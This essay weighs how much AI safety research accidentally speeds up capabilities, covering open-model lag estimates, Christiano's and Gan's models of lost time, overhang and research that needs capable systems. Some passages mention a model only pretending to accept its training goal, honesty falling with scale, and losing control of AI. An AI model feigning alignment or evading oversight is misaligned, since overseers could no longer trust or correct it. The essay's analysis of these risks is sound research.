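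The frontier gain is zero only if the most advanced laboratory stays ahead. Suppose it has 100 units of compute, which the trick makes worth 125. A rival with 90 units would go to 112.5 and still be behind. But a rival with 110 units would go to 137.5 and take the lead, so publishing the trick would move the frontier even though the previous leader already knew it.

The six-month speedup is the hardest number to estimate. Several teams are often close to the same mainstream idea, so publishing it may speed up its arrival by only a few months. Unusual theoretical research is less likely to speed anything up, but if it does, the effect may be much larger because nobody else was about to find the result.

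### How far open models trail closed ones

Most of the evidence on how far followers are behind leaders comes from comparing open models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured the gap with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

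For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the highest-scoring open model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The test is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of re-estimates from resampled benchmark data. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. The average gap was 8 points on the index, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

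For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6. Google DeepMind's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the two models may count as level under the lenient test but not under the stricter one.

Epoch AI thinks its estimate may be too low, for two reasons. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder at raising scores on public ones. The leading companies also don't always release their most capable models.

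*How far behind are open models?* found a similar difference across 17 benchmarks. It measured the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open model matching it. In January 2025, DeepSeek's open R1 model matched several scores that OpenAI's o1-preview had reached in September 2024, a lag of 4.3 months. The most recent lags were roughly 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private figure could be somewhat too high because testers often keep the questions secret by running open models through outside companies, which sometimes run them badly.

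In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in cyberattack skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February on short tasks, but only as well as Opus 4.5 from the previous November on simulated attacks against whole networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of 6 to 7 months.

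It is unclear whether the lag is growing. AISI's estimate fell from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for most of 2025, while *How far behind are open models?* found that the lag had grown since R1. Epoch AI's average rose slightly, from three months in an earlier analysis to four. These analyses use different tests, and some of the changes are small enough that the choice of models could explain them.

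All these lags give the age of the closed models that today's open models can match, not how long open developers will take to match today's best closed model. They also compare finished models rather than ideas, and a follower might understand a leader's method within weeks but still need months to get the computing power to use it.

### How quickly algorithmic gains spread

A follower can usually match an old result with much less compute than the leader used. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates how fast the required compute falls. For each of several scores on a capability index, it fits a line over time through the models that set a new low for the training compute used to reach that score. Between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of 16 a year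 according to the median line, and about 60 according to a weighted average of the lines.

The individual lines ranged from 2 times a year to about 30,000. A critic in the comments under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* took this spread as a sign that the method was unreliable, and added that later models may have had more training aimed at benchmarks. But both sides agreed that catch-up was much faster than 3 times a year, the usual estimate from older pretraining data. The analysis's overall guess is 20 times a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

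Catching up can be easier than going first because developers can use a strong model to generate training data for weaker ones, and because the strong model's existence shows that the result is possible. Neither advantage requires anyone to publish a method, so the speed of catch-up is weak evidence of how much followers gain from published research, including safety papers.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to estimate how much of each model's performance came from compute, from progress shared across the field, and from its developer's own techniques. Compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. Below the frontier, better techniques mattered much more. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro,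 a harder version of MMLU, fell 50-fold. Shared progress and private techniques contributed about equally to that drop.

The study doesn't show that published methods hardly matter to the leaders. A leader who adopts one may gain as much from it as anyone else. The study's statistical model assumes that shared progress multiplies everyone's effective compute by the same factor, estimated at 7.5 over the whole period. That factor looks small at the frontier only because the compute behind the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold. The study also left out reasoning models, and its compute figures for large closed models are uncertain estimates.

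Mertens and colleagues infer from the importance of private techniques that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that progress by developers with small budgets could slow substantially if leaders kept more of their innovations to themselves, but that these developers would still catch up in the long run as long as some progress was shared. A safety paper with a capability side effect adds to this shared progress.

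### The case for counting only frontier gains

If the main worry is how long safety researchers have before the first dangerous system appears, catch-up gains seem not to matter much, because dangerous capabilities tend to emerge at the frontier first. In AISI's tests, the models with the strongest cyber skills have consistently been closed, and two closed models in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. Helping a weaker developer reach the level the leaders were at six months ago doesn't speed up the leaders' next model unless it changes how the leaders behave.

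Much safety research also uses models well below the frontier. Researchers outside the leading companies who want to retrain a model or study its internal activity generally need its weights, so they use open models, as Huang and colleagues did with s1.1-32B. If every point of absolute gain counted against a paper, researchers might abandon useful safety work to avoid giving a weak model abilities that stronger models already have.

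Some people go further and say that work below the state of the art isn't capability work at all. The claim came up in a forum discussion about whether people worried about AI risk should avoid capability research. One participant thought that avoiding it did these people more harm than good, because they would learn much more by trying to set a record on Atari games. The participant also put the effect of one bright doctoral student on the arrival of powerful AI at "about zero".

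Another participant replied that working on capabilities means advancing the state of the art, which neither learning the field nor most machine learning research does. They had spent six months studying reinforcement learning and transformers without improving anything "beyond the level that humanity was capable of before". They also predicted that most alignment researchers would not say a startup that sells products built on existing models is doing capability work.

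This definition works well for a student who repeats known experiments, but badly for the invented training trick. One laboratory was already using the trick, so humanity was already capable of it. Publishing it would therefore not be capability work, even though every other developer would get 25% more effective compute. The definition would also count in full a discovery that someone else would have made a month later.

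A third participant agreed that most doctoral research contributes little to general capabilities. Their example was earlier language research that adapted small networks to single tasks, much of which became irrelevant once large general models arrived. But they rejected the argument that one person's effect on capabilities is about zero. Most people's expected effect on solving alignment is tiny too, so someone who ignores small effects would also have to ignore the benefits of their safety research. An assessor therefore has to compare the harm and the benefit at the same scale, though this argument doesn't show that the harm is larger.

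### The case for counting catch-up gains

A catch-up gain can give many more people access to a dangerous capability. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed systems to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the same safeguards. Developers can't withdraw an open model after releasing it, and users can often remove its safeguards. If the invented trick put open developers five weeks ahead of schedule, it would shorten a lag of 4 to 7 months by between a sixth and a little over a quarter. Few safety papers save anything like 20% of compute, but a gain that doesn't advance the frontier could still matter to these defenders.

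By August 2026, open models had also become useful for much of the work that people pay for. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agentic tasks that had driven Anthropic's revenue growth. When followers can offer close substitutes, a leader has a commercial reason to release its next model sooner and test it less. Kapelko assumes this effect in modeling the race. The lag estimates don't show how strongly leaders react, so this part of the case is plausible but unmeasured.

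Small gains can also add up. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese developers, Minimax and Zhipu AI, combined. One technique that raises effective compute by 25% does little to close a tenfold gap, but ten of them would multiply a follower's effective compute by 1.25¹⁰, or about 9.3. That would nearly close the gap if the leader already had all ten, and each of the ten papers could then truthfully report no frontier gain.

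Counting only frontier gains is also hard in practice, because outsiders can't see which methods the leading laboratories have. A researcher who assumes that these laboratories already use a method may be wrong, and the assumption is convenient for anyone who wants to publish.

It is better to count both kinds of gain separately, because they shorten different periods. A frontier gain shortens the time until any developer has a dangerous capability, and a catch-up gain shortens the time from then until many others have it. A safety researcher who mainly fears losing control of the most advanced system should therefore care more about frontier gains, while one who mainly fears misuse has more reason to worry about catch-up gains.

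### A safety paper tested on an open model

When a safety team reports that its method raised an open model's reasoning score by 3 points, it has measured an absolute gain. The method could also advance the frontier even if that model is behind it, because researchers often try new ideas on small models first, as Fu and colleagues did with H3. That depends on whether the leading developers lack the method and whether it would still work on their models.

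A safety method's effect on a small model can be a poor guide to its effect at the frontier. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared modern transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network. As Epoch AI describes the results, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10¹⁵ operations of training compute and 26 times as efficient with 30 times that much compute. Most of the smaller innovations in the study didn't depend on scale in this way. The largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ operations, so the study's estimates for frontier-sized models, at around 10²³, are long extrapolations. A safety team could test its own method on several sizes of the same model. If the capability gain grew with size, the team would have a reason to worry about the frontier even if the gain on the smallest model was negligible.

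The team could also try the method on an older open model and the strongest one available. Suppose it adds 5 points to the older model and nothing to the strongest, on a test where both have room to improve. Most likely, the strongest model's developers had already gotten the same benefit another way, so the method would probably help only developers who are further behind. If it adds 5 points to both, a frontier gain is still possible.

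Improving a mid-ranking open model doesn't by itself reduce the lag between open and closed models, because the lag depends on the best open model. The lag shrinks only if the developer of that model, or someone else with its weights, uses the method. On Epoch AI's stricter test, 8 index points corresponded to about six months, so raising the best open model by 1 point would make up roughly three weeks. This conversion is crude, but it estimates how much time a catch-up gain makes up, which a paper that reports only a change in benchmark score does not.

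## Weighing safety gained against time lost

Once researchers have expressed a side effect in weeks, they still have to compare it with the safety gained. A safety-capabilities ratio can give a bad answer, as the critic in the 2023 forum exchange showed by comparing two projects. The first yields 10 units of safety and 1 unit of capability, and the second yields 1 unit of safety and no capability, with each unit taking about the same labour to discover. The ratio favours the second project, but the critic preferred the first.

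Suppose a mixed project adds ten units of safety and one unit of capability, while a clean project adds one unit of safety and no capability. A researcher who could finish ten clean projects in the time the mixed one takes should do those instead. But if the choice is between one clean project and the mixed one, the clean project is better only if one unit of capability does more harm than nine units of safety do good. The mixed project's 10-to-1 ratio also doesn't show whether it is worth doing at all, because that depends on how much harm the one unit of capability does.

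The critic proposed subtraction instead:

value = safety progress − X × acceleration

Acceleration is how much sooner dangerous capability arrives because of the project. X is the amount of safety progress worth as much as one unit of time. Suppose one unit of capability brings dangerous systems a week closer. The first project is worth 10 − X and the second 1. If X is below 9 units a week, the first project is better. If X is between 9 and 10, the first still does some good, but the second does more. If X is above 10, the first is harmful.

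The harm from losing time depends on what people would have done with it. If dangerous systems arrive a month early, safety researchers lose a month of work, and so do the legislators, security teams and others who were preparing. The harm is large if they would have done a lot of useful preparation in that month, and zero if they would all have wasted it.

The critic complained that people who worry about externalities had not produced reasonable rough calculations. An older project proposal, *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, had found that people who don't worry about them lacked careful analysis too. Many safety researchers thought they need not worry about advancing capabilities, mainly because someone else would probably do the same work within six months. The proposal mostly agreed, but warned that nobody had examined the question systematically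 and that researchers who wanted to continue their work had a motive to believe they need not worry.

### Christiano's model

Paul Christiano gave a rough calculation in a comment under Conjecture's 2023 post against accelerating AI. It uses three quantities.

A is the share of AI researchers who work on existential safety. Christiano put it at 1% or 10%, depending on how broadly one defines the work.

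B is how much those researchers would accelerate capabilities if they ignored side effects when choosing safety projects, divided by how much they would accelerate capabilities by working on them directly. He guessed that B was 10%.

C is the harm of accelerating capabilities by a month (X), divided by the benefit of accelerating safety research by a month. It is the number of months by which safety research must be accelerated to offset that harm. Christiano set C at 10, treating safety research as about a tenth of all the useful preparation going on.

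In one month, safety researchers produce a month of safety progress. If they had all worked on capabilities instead, they would have added about A months of capability progress. Their safety work adds a fraction B of that as a side effect, or A × B months, and each of those months removes C months of safety progress. The side effects therefore cancel a share A × B × C of the value of the safety work. If B is 10% and C is 10, this share is 10% when A is 10% and 1% when A is 1%.

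Christiano thought even this range was too high. He had assumed that safety research accounts for only a tenth of what makes the world safer, but that capability research accounts for everything that brings dangerous systems closer. More computing power, experience with products and a growing workforce also bring them closer, and he put the share due to capability research below 30%. That would reduce the range to 0.3% to 3%, and his own estimate was about 1%.

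The value of B strongly affects the result. Christiano said other people in the safety community seemed to put B at about 1 (100%), or at 10 (1,000%) for "good alignment work". This table keeps C at 10 and leaves out his correction.

| B | Share of value cancelled if A = 1% | Share of value cancelled if A = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 100% | 10% | 100% |
| 1,000% | 100% | 1,000% |

Safety work does no net good if its side effects cancel 100% of its benefit, and it does harm above that. Christiano wrote that externalities become worth thinking about if B is 100% and a major consideration if it is 1,000%. If A is 10%, his claim about a B of 100% is an understatement, because the side effects would cancel all of the benefit, or 30% of it after his correction.

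A value of 1,000% for B is implausible for the whole field, because safety researchers would have to advance capabilities ten times as much by accident as they could on purpose. It is more plausible for a few exceptional results.

Christiano also thought that if safety researchers avoided 30% of possible topics, they would lose much more than 30% of their output, because they would crowd into the remaining topics and get diminishing returns. He guessed the loss would be at least two to four times as large. The upper figure can't be literally right, since it implies losing 120% of the output, but even a 30% loss is far more than the 1% to 10% lost to side effects in his model.

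However, that comparison assumes that researchers avoid topics more or less at random. Suppose side effects cancel 10% of the field's value and all come from 5% of the projects. If every project contributes equally to safety, those few projects do twice as much harm as good, and dropping them reduces the field's output by only about 5%. A small average side effect is a good reason not to burden every researcher with the problem, but it is weak evidence about a project that someone already suspects.

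C is also disputed. Nate Soares, of MIRI, has argued that alignment research has to happen largely in sequence, while many people can advance capabilities in parallel. If one problem needs five years of consecutive steps, adding researchers can't make up for a lost month, so C could be very large for any work that isn't part of the sequence. Christiano disagreed and said Soares had offered no real evidence or argument for the claim.

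### How many days a 1% speed-up costs

The critic in the forum exchange made a similar estimate without C. If 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about side effects, they would speed up AI progress by less than 1%. The critic reasoned that even 10% more people working directly on capabilities would speed it up by only about 3%, because researchers get in one another's way and much of the progress depends on computing power. Safety researchers, who aren't trying to speed up progress, would add less. The critic called this a rough argument that the facts of a particular case could overturn.

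If accidental acceleration is a tenth of deliberate acceleration, as Christiano guessed, the 3% becomes 0.3%. The table converts both figures into time. For example, at 1% extra speed, ten years of progress takes 10/1.01 years, which is 36 days less.

| Speed-up | Dangerous systems ten years away | Dangerous systems two years away |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36 days | 7 days |
| 0.3% | 11 days | 2 days |

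These are the combined effects of all safety researchers over the whole period. If C is 10, losing 36 days does as much harm as losing 360 days of safety research, or about 10% of the ten years' work. This matches Christiano's upper figure but doesn't independently support it, because both calculations use much the same guesses.

A shorter horizon reduces the days lost, but it also gives safety researchers less time to do good, so the share of value cancelled stays the same unless C changes. A day may also be worth more when fewer are left. A commenter under *a note about differential technological development* considered the period from when people understand the basic shape of what will lead to AGI until a system reaches strong superintelligence, and guessed that each doubling of it would be worth roughly 0.5% to 1% of the value of the future.

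A 1% speed-up throughout that period shortens it by about 0.014 doublings, which reduces the future's value by 0.007% to 0.014%. The loss is the same whether the period lasts ten years or two, so each lost day does five times as much damage in the shorter one. If ten years of safety research improved humanity's prospects by one percentage point, the speed-up would cancel about 1% of the benefit. The commenter's figure is only an intuition, but it shows how X could rise as time runs out.

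Conjecture argued that small capability gains shorten the time remaining by more than they seem to, because early progress is exponential and its effects compound. Its graph showed a slightly higher curve reaching a lethal level of capability much sooner. Rohin Shah, who has worked on alignment at DeepMind, replied that the "small" gain in the graph equalled a third to a half of the time remaining. He said that in an exponential model, a gain shortens the timeline by exactly the time the rest of the field would have needed to make it, with no extra effect from compounding.

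For example, suppose that capability doubles every eight months and a paper raises it by 2%. The deadline then comes 8 × log 1.02 / log 2 = 0.23 months, or seven days, earlier, whether the paper appears one year or ten years before the deadline.

Shah's rule still gives the right answer under hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising, although another commenter suggested it might not. If the growth rate is proportional to capability, a 2% gain saves about 72 days when it comes ten years before the deadline and 14 days when it comes two years before, because the field is slower early on and would have taken longer to make the same gain. An early paper could have a larger effect than the rule implies if it attracted additional investment. Conjecture made that argument too, but did not estimate the effect.

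### Valuable ideas, rare effects and false solutions

Another participant in the 2023 exchange thought that counting researchers understates the influence of people who work on safety. The participant saw safety researchers as unusually good at picturing what advanced AI would look like, and more interested in new designs than in making networks bigger. The participant gave H3 and the critic's own early work on human feedback as examples.

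The critic replied that safety researchers do have such ideas but that most seem irrelevant to progress. Capability researchers have plenty of clever ideas too, and the critic thought the field had consistently overrated cleverness compared with spending money on larger networks. In the critic's view, if safety-minded people had accelerated AI, they had done so mostly by correcting this mistake sooner, especially when OpenAI trained GPT-3. Training GPT-3 was a deliberate capability advance, not a side effect of safety research. The induction-heads study made only a limited contribution to H3, which fits the critic's view, though it is only one case.

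A stronger reason to doubt a low B is that the effects of research are probably very uneven. Suppose that 1,000 safety papers together bring dangerous systems 36 days closer, and that one paper causes all of it. The average is 52 minutes per paper, but someone who examined 20 random papers would have a 98% chance of finding no effect. Researchers who judge B by the ordinary papers they know could easily miss most of the acceleration.

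Safety gains are probably uneven as well. If the same few discoveries produce most of the safety and most of the acceleration, researchers who avoided them would also lose much of the safety benefit. The formula can account for this only if the assessor estimates both effects for the particular project rather than assuming the project is average.

Research can also do harm without any acceleration. A method might get a model to pursue the goal its designers specify during training but fail to detect a model that only pretends to have accepted it. The method adds no capability, but a company that mistakes it for a complete solution may deploy a system it would otherwise have held back. This method is ideal by the ratio, and also by the formula if "safety progress" means progress on a technical problem. To judge it correctly, an assessor has to count its effect on what people will do, which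 could make the formula's first term negative.

Researchers could publish the method and its flaws, but this won't help much if the company doesn't believe the flaws matter. The harm is also smaller if the company would have deployed its system anyway. Christiano thought that many objections to safety work stem from doubt that it makes anyone safer. He argued that critics who have this doubt should say so directly, because research that doesn't help isn't worth doing even if it has no side effects.

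### What a month of delay is worth

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives a more formal account of what people lose when time runs out. It models a lab that divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months.

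Gan measures danger as a hazard, the rate per month at which people irreversibly lose control of AI. Safety research builds knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later model. If a lab pauses briefly and then continues exactly as before, the benefit is

value of a month = learning × hazard still ahead − hazard of waiting

At the start of the period, learning is 0.086, so a month of ordinary safety research removes about 8.3% of all later hazard. The remaining hazard is 1.386, which corresponds to a 75% probability of catastrophe. Waiting a month adds only 0.00235, because the first model is not yet very dangerous. A month therefore reduces cumulative hazard by a net 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.00235, or about 0.117.

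An extra month of safety knowledge without any delay would be worth 0.086 × 1.386, or 0.119. This is almost the same as the value of a month of delay, so C is about 1 in this model, compared with Christiano's 10. The estimates differ mainly because Gan's model includes no preparation outside the lab, whereas Christiano assumed that safety research was only a tenth of what mattered. The difference has little to do with how dangerous AI is. If the hazard were ten times lower at every stage, a month of delay and a month of safety research would both be worth a tenth as much, and C would still be about 1.

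The value of a month of delay falls during the takeoff period and becomes negative at month 15.9, because by then the current model is itself dangerous and new knowledge has less future hazard to prevent. The value also depends on how the lab uses the time. If the lab moves its capability-research compute to safety during the pause, a month at the start is worth 0.255, and delay is worthwhile until month 16.7. If it gives all its compute to customers, delay is worthwhile only until month 14.8. If nobody learns anything about safety, a pause of this kind only prolongs the danger.

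Christiano expected time to be more valuable later, because safety researchers can then study more relevant systems and the rest of the world takes the risk more seriously. Gan finds that delaying a pause is better under some conditions. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period and half of early knowledge becomes obsolete, the best time to begin a 12-month pause is month 9.2. Starting then reduces the probability of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for a pause at the start. If productivity stays constant and no knowledge is lost, starting immediately is best.

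These figures are illustrative, as Gan says. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the 75% to 40%, a judgment also taken from that example. The model therefore assumes that delay is valuable and can't confirm it. It is more useful for showing what would make X rise, fall or change sign. The timing comparison also leaves out capability gains from safety research, so it estimates how much lost months matter but not how many months are lost because of a safety paper.

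### What has changed by 2026

Christiano counted people, but AI systems now do some of the research, including safety research done by Chen and colleagues' agents. The number of researchers is therefore a worse guide to A than it was in 2023, and the split of compute may be a better guide. Gan assumes that a lab at full speed uses 50% of its compute for capability research and 5% for safety, which would put A near the top of Christiano's range. B could also rise if safety teams build research agents that capability teams can reuse.

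When AI speeds up AI research, the field takes less time to make a given improvement, so by Shah's rule that improvement brings the deadline forward by less. In Gan's scenario, research becomes 28 times as fast over the takeoff period, and the second half of the capability range takes only three months. The growth of computing power has a similar effect. If a discovery let labs skip the first month of the period, Gan's equations imply that the labs would finish only about 11 days sooner, because they would reach each later stage with less compute.

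Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates that giving capability research one more percentage point of compute would end the period about three days (0.11 months) sooner. A safety method that made every lab's capability research compute 2% more productive would have the same effect. At that pace, Gan values a month at 0.083, so losing the three days would be about as bad as losing two days of the labs' usual safety research. With C at 10, it would be about as bad as losing a month of that research.

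Better AI tools can also raise X. Gan reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks current models let safety researchers get much more done than they could a few years ago. If so, losing a month now means losing more safety progress than losing a month in 2023 did. But each new safety project also achieves more, so C rises only if other preparation has improved even faster.

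Amodei also argues that slower capability progress could give alignment, interpretability and testing another year or two. His support for slowing down is some evidence that people with inside knowledge consider time valuable, though it doesn't measure X. His support affects acceleration only if labs slow down. In September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race because each lab gains as much from going faster as before. A capability side effect would therefore still reduce the time available for safety work.

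A binding limit could change this, depending on what it restricts. Under a ceiling on monthly risk, a lab has to slow down whenever it would otherwise exceed the ceiling. If a safety paper made the lab's capability research more efficient, the lab could save compute but could not go faster until it had made its systems safer. A limit on the share of compute for capability research would not prevent the speedup, because the lab could make more progress with the same share.

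Some proposals for slowing down would make side effects more important. One option from the AI Futures Project would reserve at least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. Suppose safety research advances capabilities a tenth as much as capability research does with the same compute. The safety share would then raise the effective compute for capability research from 5% to 7.5%. With the square-root returns that Gan assumes, capability would advance about 22% faster than the regulator intended.

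Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, similarly concludes that a regulator loses little by fixing the compute shares before knowing how productive safety research will be, unless safety research also advances capabilities.

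## When faster capability progress might help safety

These calculations count lost time as a harm, but it may not always be one. In 2023, Paul Christiano argued that some early capability gains slow later progress, when time matters more. Other researchers argue that certain safety problems can't be studied until capable systems exist, that some ways of gaining capability make systems easier to inspect, or that some abilities help defenders more than attackers. If any of these arguments holds for a particular project, its side effect on capability could be harmless or useful.

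### Overhang

An overhang is unused potential for progress. If developers have enough computing power for a much better AI system but don't yet know how to use it, capability may jump when they find a method. Regulators, security teams and safety researchers would then have less time to adjust than if the same progress had come gradually.

Christiano's example was language-model agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in steps. Companies were spending billions of dollars on bigger models. If they spent only millions on agents, a small investment in agents later could suddenly make the bigger models much more useful. Improving agents early would use up easy gains that someone would otherwise make later, with more powerful models.

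Christiano guessed that speeding up AI progress by one day through better agents would slow later progress by half a day, and he considered anything from 0 to 0.9 days reasonable. Even at 0.9, dangerous systems would arrive sooner overall, so the trade is worthwhile only if later days are more valuable. He guessed that a day of technical safety work would be worth about twice as much once AI systems were very powerful, and a day of policy work more than that. At double the value, half a day gained later would make up for the day lost. If later progress slowed by only a tenth of a day, later days would have to be worth ten times as much to break even.

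This can't justify capability gains in general. Bringing every kind of progress forward by a day brings dangerous systems forward by exactly a day, so the time given back must average zero across all areas. Christiano expected neglected areas to give back time because they have room to grow later. He expected the amount to be negative for heavily funded areas such as computing hardware. He thought speeding up agents might be good on balance, partly because he considered them safer systems, but he still discouraged anyone from speeding them up to improve safety.

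In Gan's model, whether time for safety research is worth more later depends on how much more productive the research becomes and how quickly early knowledge goes out of date.

*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, written in August 2023, distinguishes the claim that a pause does net harm because of overhang from the weaker claim that a pause helps less than one would think. People often conflate the two. Withholding a method is like a small pause. If faster progress later makes up half of each day of delay, that supports only the weaker claim, unless the time lost later is worth at least twice as much as the time gained now.

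AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, examined several hundred graphs of technological progress in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023). It looked for cases where an outside event stopped progress and fast catch-up growth followed, and found no good examples. The closest was the land speed record, which hardly moved between 1939 and 1963. Engines kept improving during and after the Second World War, but jet engines were not widely available to private buyers until after 1958. The first jet-powered record came in 1963, and speeds then rose extremely fast for two years without quite returning to the old trend.

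AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, investors and skilled workers leave a restricted field, and suppliers have less reason to improve its inputs. A commenter on the site replied that AI may differ because its bottleneck could be computing power, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not frontier development pauses.

Those reasons apply to a ban on a whole technology. They are a weaker objection when one safety team withholds one method, because the rest of the field keeps its money, staff and hardware, and can use the method as soon as it appears. But withholding one method also causes a smaller jump. The hypothetical training trick that saves 20% of compute was equivalent to about five weeks of ordinary software progress, so releasing it late would cause a jump of that size. Ten such tricks released together would cause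 a jump of almost a year. Overhang is therefore a more serious objection to a rule that the whole field follows for years than to one researcher's decision.

A good test of the overhang argument would be to watch a leading lab stop doing larger training runs and later resume. In *Cruxes for overhang*, AI Impacts guesses that the result would be somewhere between the lab returning to its old rate of progress and catching up to where it would have been without the pause. Catching up would support the argument. By October 2026, no leading lab had paused for long enough to settle this.

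Investment in agents grew after 2023, and Cloutier and colleagues say coding and agentic tasks drove Anthropic's revenue growth. This fits Christiano's premise that a neglected area would attract money later. But it doesn't show the most important part of the argument, that more work on agents in 2023 would have slowed progress in 2026.

### Problems that appear only in capable systems

A weak model can't carry out a complicated deception, so researchers can learn only so much about deception by studying weak models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out this argument before criticising its use to support faster development. To prevent an AI takeover, researchers need to align systems with human-level or greater abilities in many areas, and it is often hard to tell whether results from weaker systems will apply to them.

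Less dramatic changes in AI systems also create new problems to study. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* gives several examples. Models that accept long documents give attackers new ways to attack them, models that handle images need new tests of factual accuracy, and a change of architecture may require new interpretability methods.

Christiano made a related case for building simple safety methods first. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they weren't interested in how it might fail with more advanced systems. He worked on RLHF partly so that people could observe and fix those failures.

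Hendrycks and Mazeika don't accept this as a reason for safety researchers to advance capabilities, which are not neglected. Safety researchers can work on existing problems while the rest of the field builds stronger systems, and study those systems once they exist.

The argument also has a gap, because faster progress can bring the danger forward as much as the chance to study it. Suppose the first systems with a certain failure are 24 months away and systems able to cause a catastrophe through it are 36 months away, leaving 12 months to study the failure. If a safety paper brings both dates forward by a month, researchers still have 12 months, but everyone loses a month of other preparation. The paper helps only if it brings the first date forward by more than the second. That could happen if later progress slowed down, as in the overhang argument, or if the capability gain made a failure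 visible without making systems much more dangerous.

A lasting increase in the speed of progress is worse, because it shortens those 12 months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suppose that racing doubles the speed of development. Each generation of AI systems is then available for half as long before a stronger one replaces it, so researchers make less safety progress with each generation. If safety research needs capable systems, that is a reason to spend longer at each level of capability rather than to reach it sooner. This reply is mainly about races between nations and companies, and one paper's side effect would change the speed of progress far less.

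Soares's view that alignment research is largely sequential also counts against a common defence of work with capability side effects, which is that it advances alignment more than capability. In his toy model, alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Large teams can do 900 of these in parallel, in five-year pieces, but the other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 consecutive years. If AGI is 26 years away, a project that brings it two years closer leaves too little time for the four long pieces. Alignment would then fail even if the project completed all 900 of the other person-years and so had an excellent ratio of safety to capability progress.

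The toy model assumes its conclusion by making those pieces 25 years long, but it does show that researchers can't simply add up safety progress, because some kinds can't replace others. This matters most for the claim that many people will work on alignment once capable systems exist. Soares thinks these people would mostly speed up the parallel work, while the conceptual work might need researchers to rethink the field several times.

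Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives some support to a weaker version of this premise. It argues that research effort can't be parallelised without limit, contrary to a common assumption in models of automated AI research. But the same limit would slow capability research, so the paper doesn't show that alignment is unusually sequential.

To justify a capability side effect on these grounds, a team would have to identify an important failure that weaker systems don't show, that nobody can reproduce in them artificially, and that the team can't study in any existing system. Research since 2023 has more often met the first condition than the third. Huang and colleagues needed a reasoning model to discover that reasoning training could make a model more harmful, but they could use one that already existed. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues also tested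 existing models when they found that honesty fell with scale.

Safety teams that rely on other people's systems may have to wait several months for an open model to catch up with the closed ones. This delays some studies, but a safety team can't fix the delay by advancing the frontier. It would need access to closed models or better open ones, and better open models would also help people who want to misuse them.

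### Capability gained through understanding

Developers can improve a model by trying many changes and keeping those that raise its score, or by working out why it fails and designing a fix. The second approach might give them a better understanding of how the model works. If so, a capability gain from interpretability would also make the model somewhat safer.

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 post by Evan Hubinger, gives Hubinger's interpretation of why Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, thought faster capability progress might help safety. With better interpretability tools, engineers could design models deliberately and might understand where they would fail. The field's norms could also change. Few developers expect to understand the inside of a model, so ignorance seems normal. If they understood part of each model, they might be more troubled by the parts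 they didn't understand.

Olah accepted that this would probably speed up capabilities, but he was willing to bet that the good would outweigh the harm. According to *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, he thought the main question was whether deliberate design could beat automated methods, such as programs that search through possible network architectures. If it could, the field would progress faster and by a safer method. Otherwise, interpretability wouldn't speed up capabilities much and would still be useful for checking models.

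Other developers may get the capability gain from interpretability research without adopting the slower, more careful way of working that was supposed to make up for it. They can use an insight from that research to narrow the options they search, then go back to trial and error.

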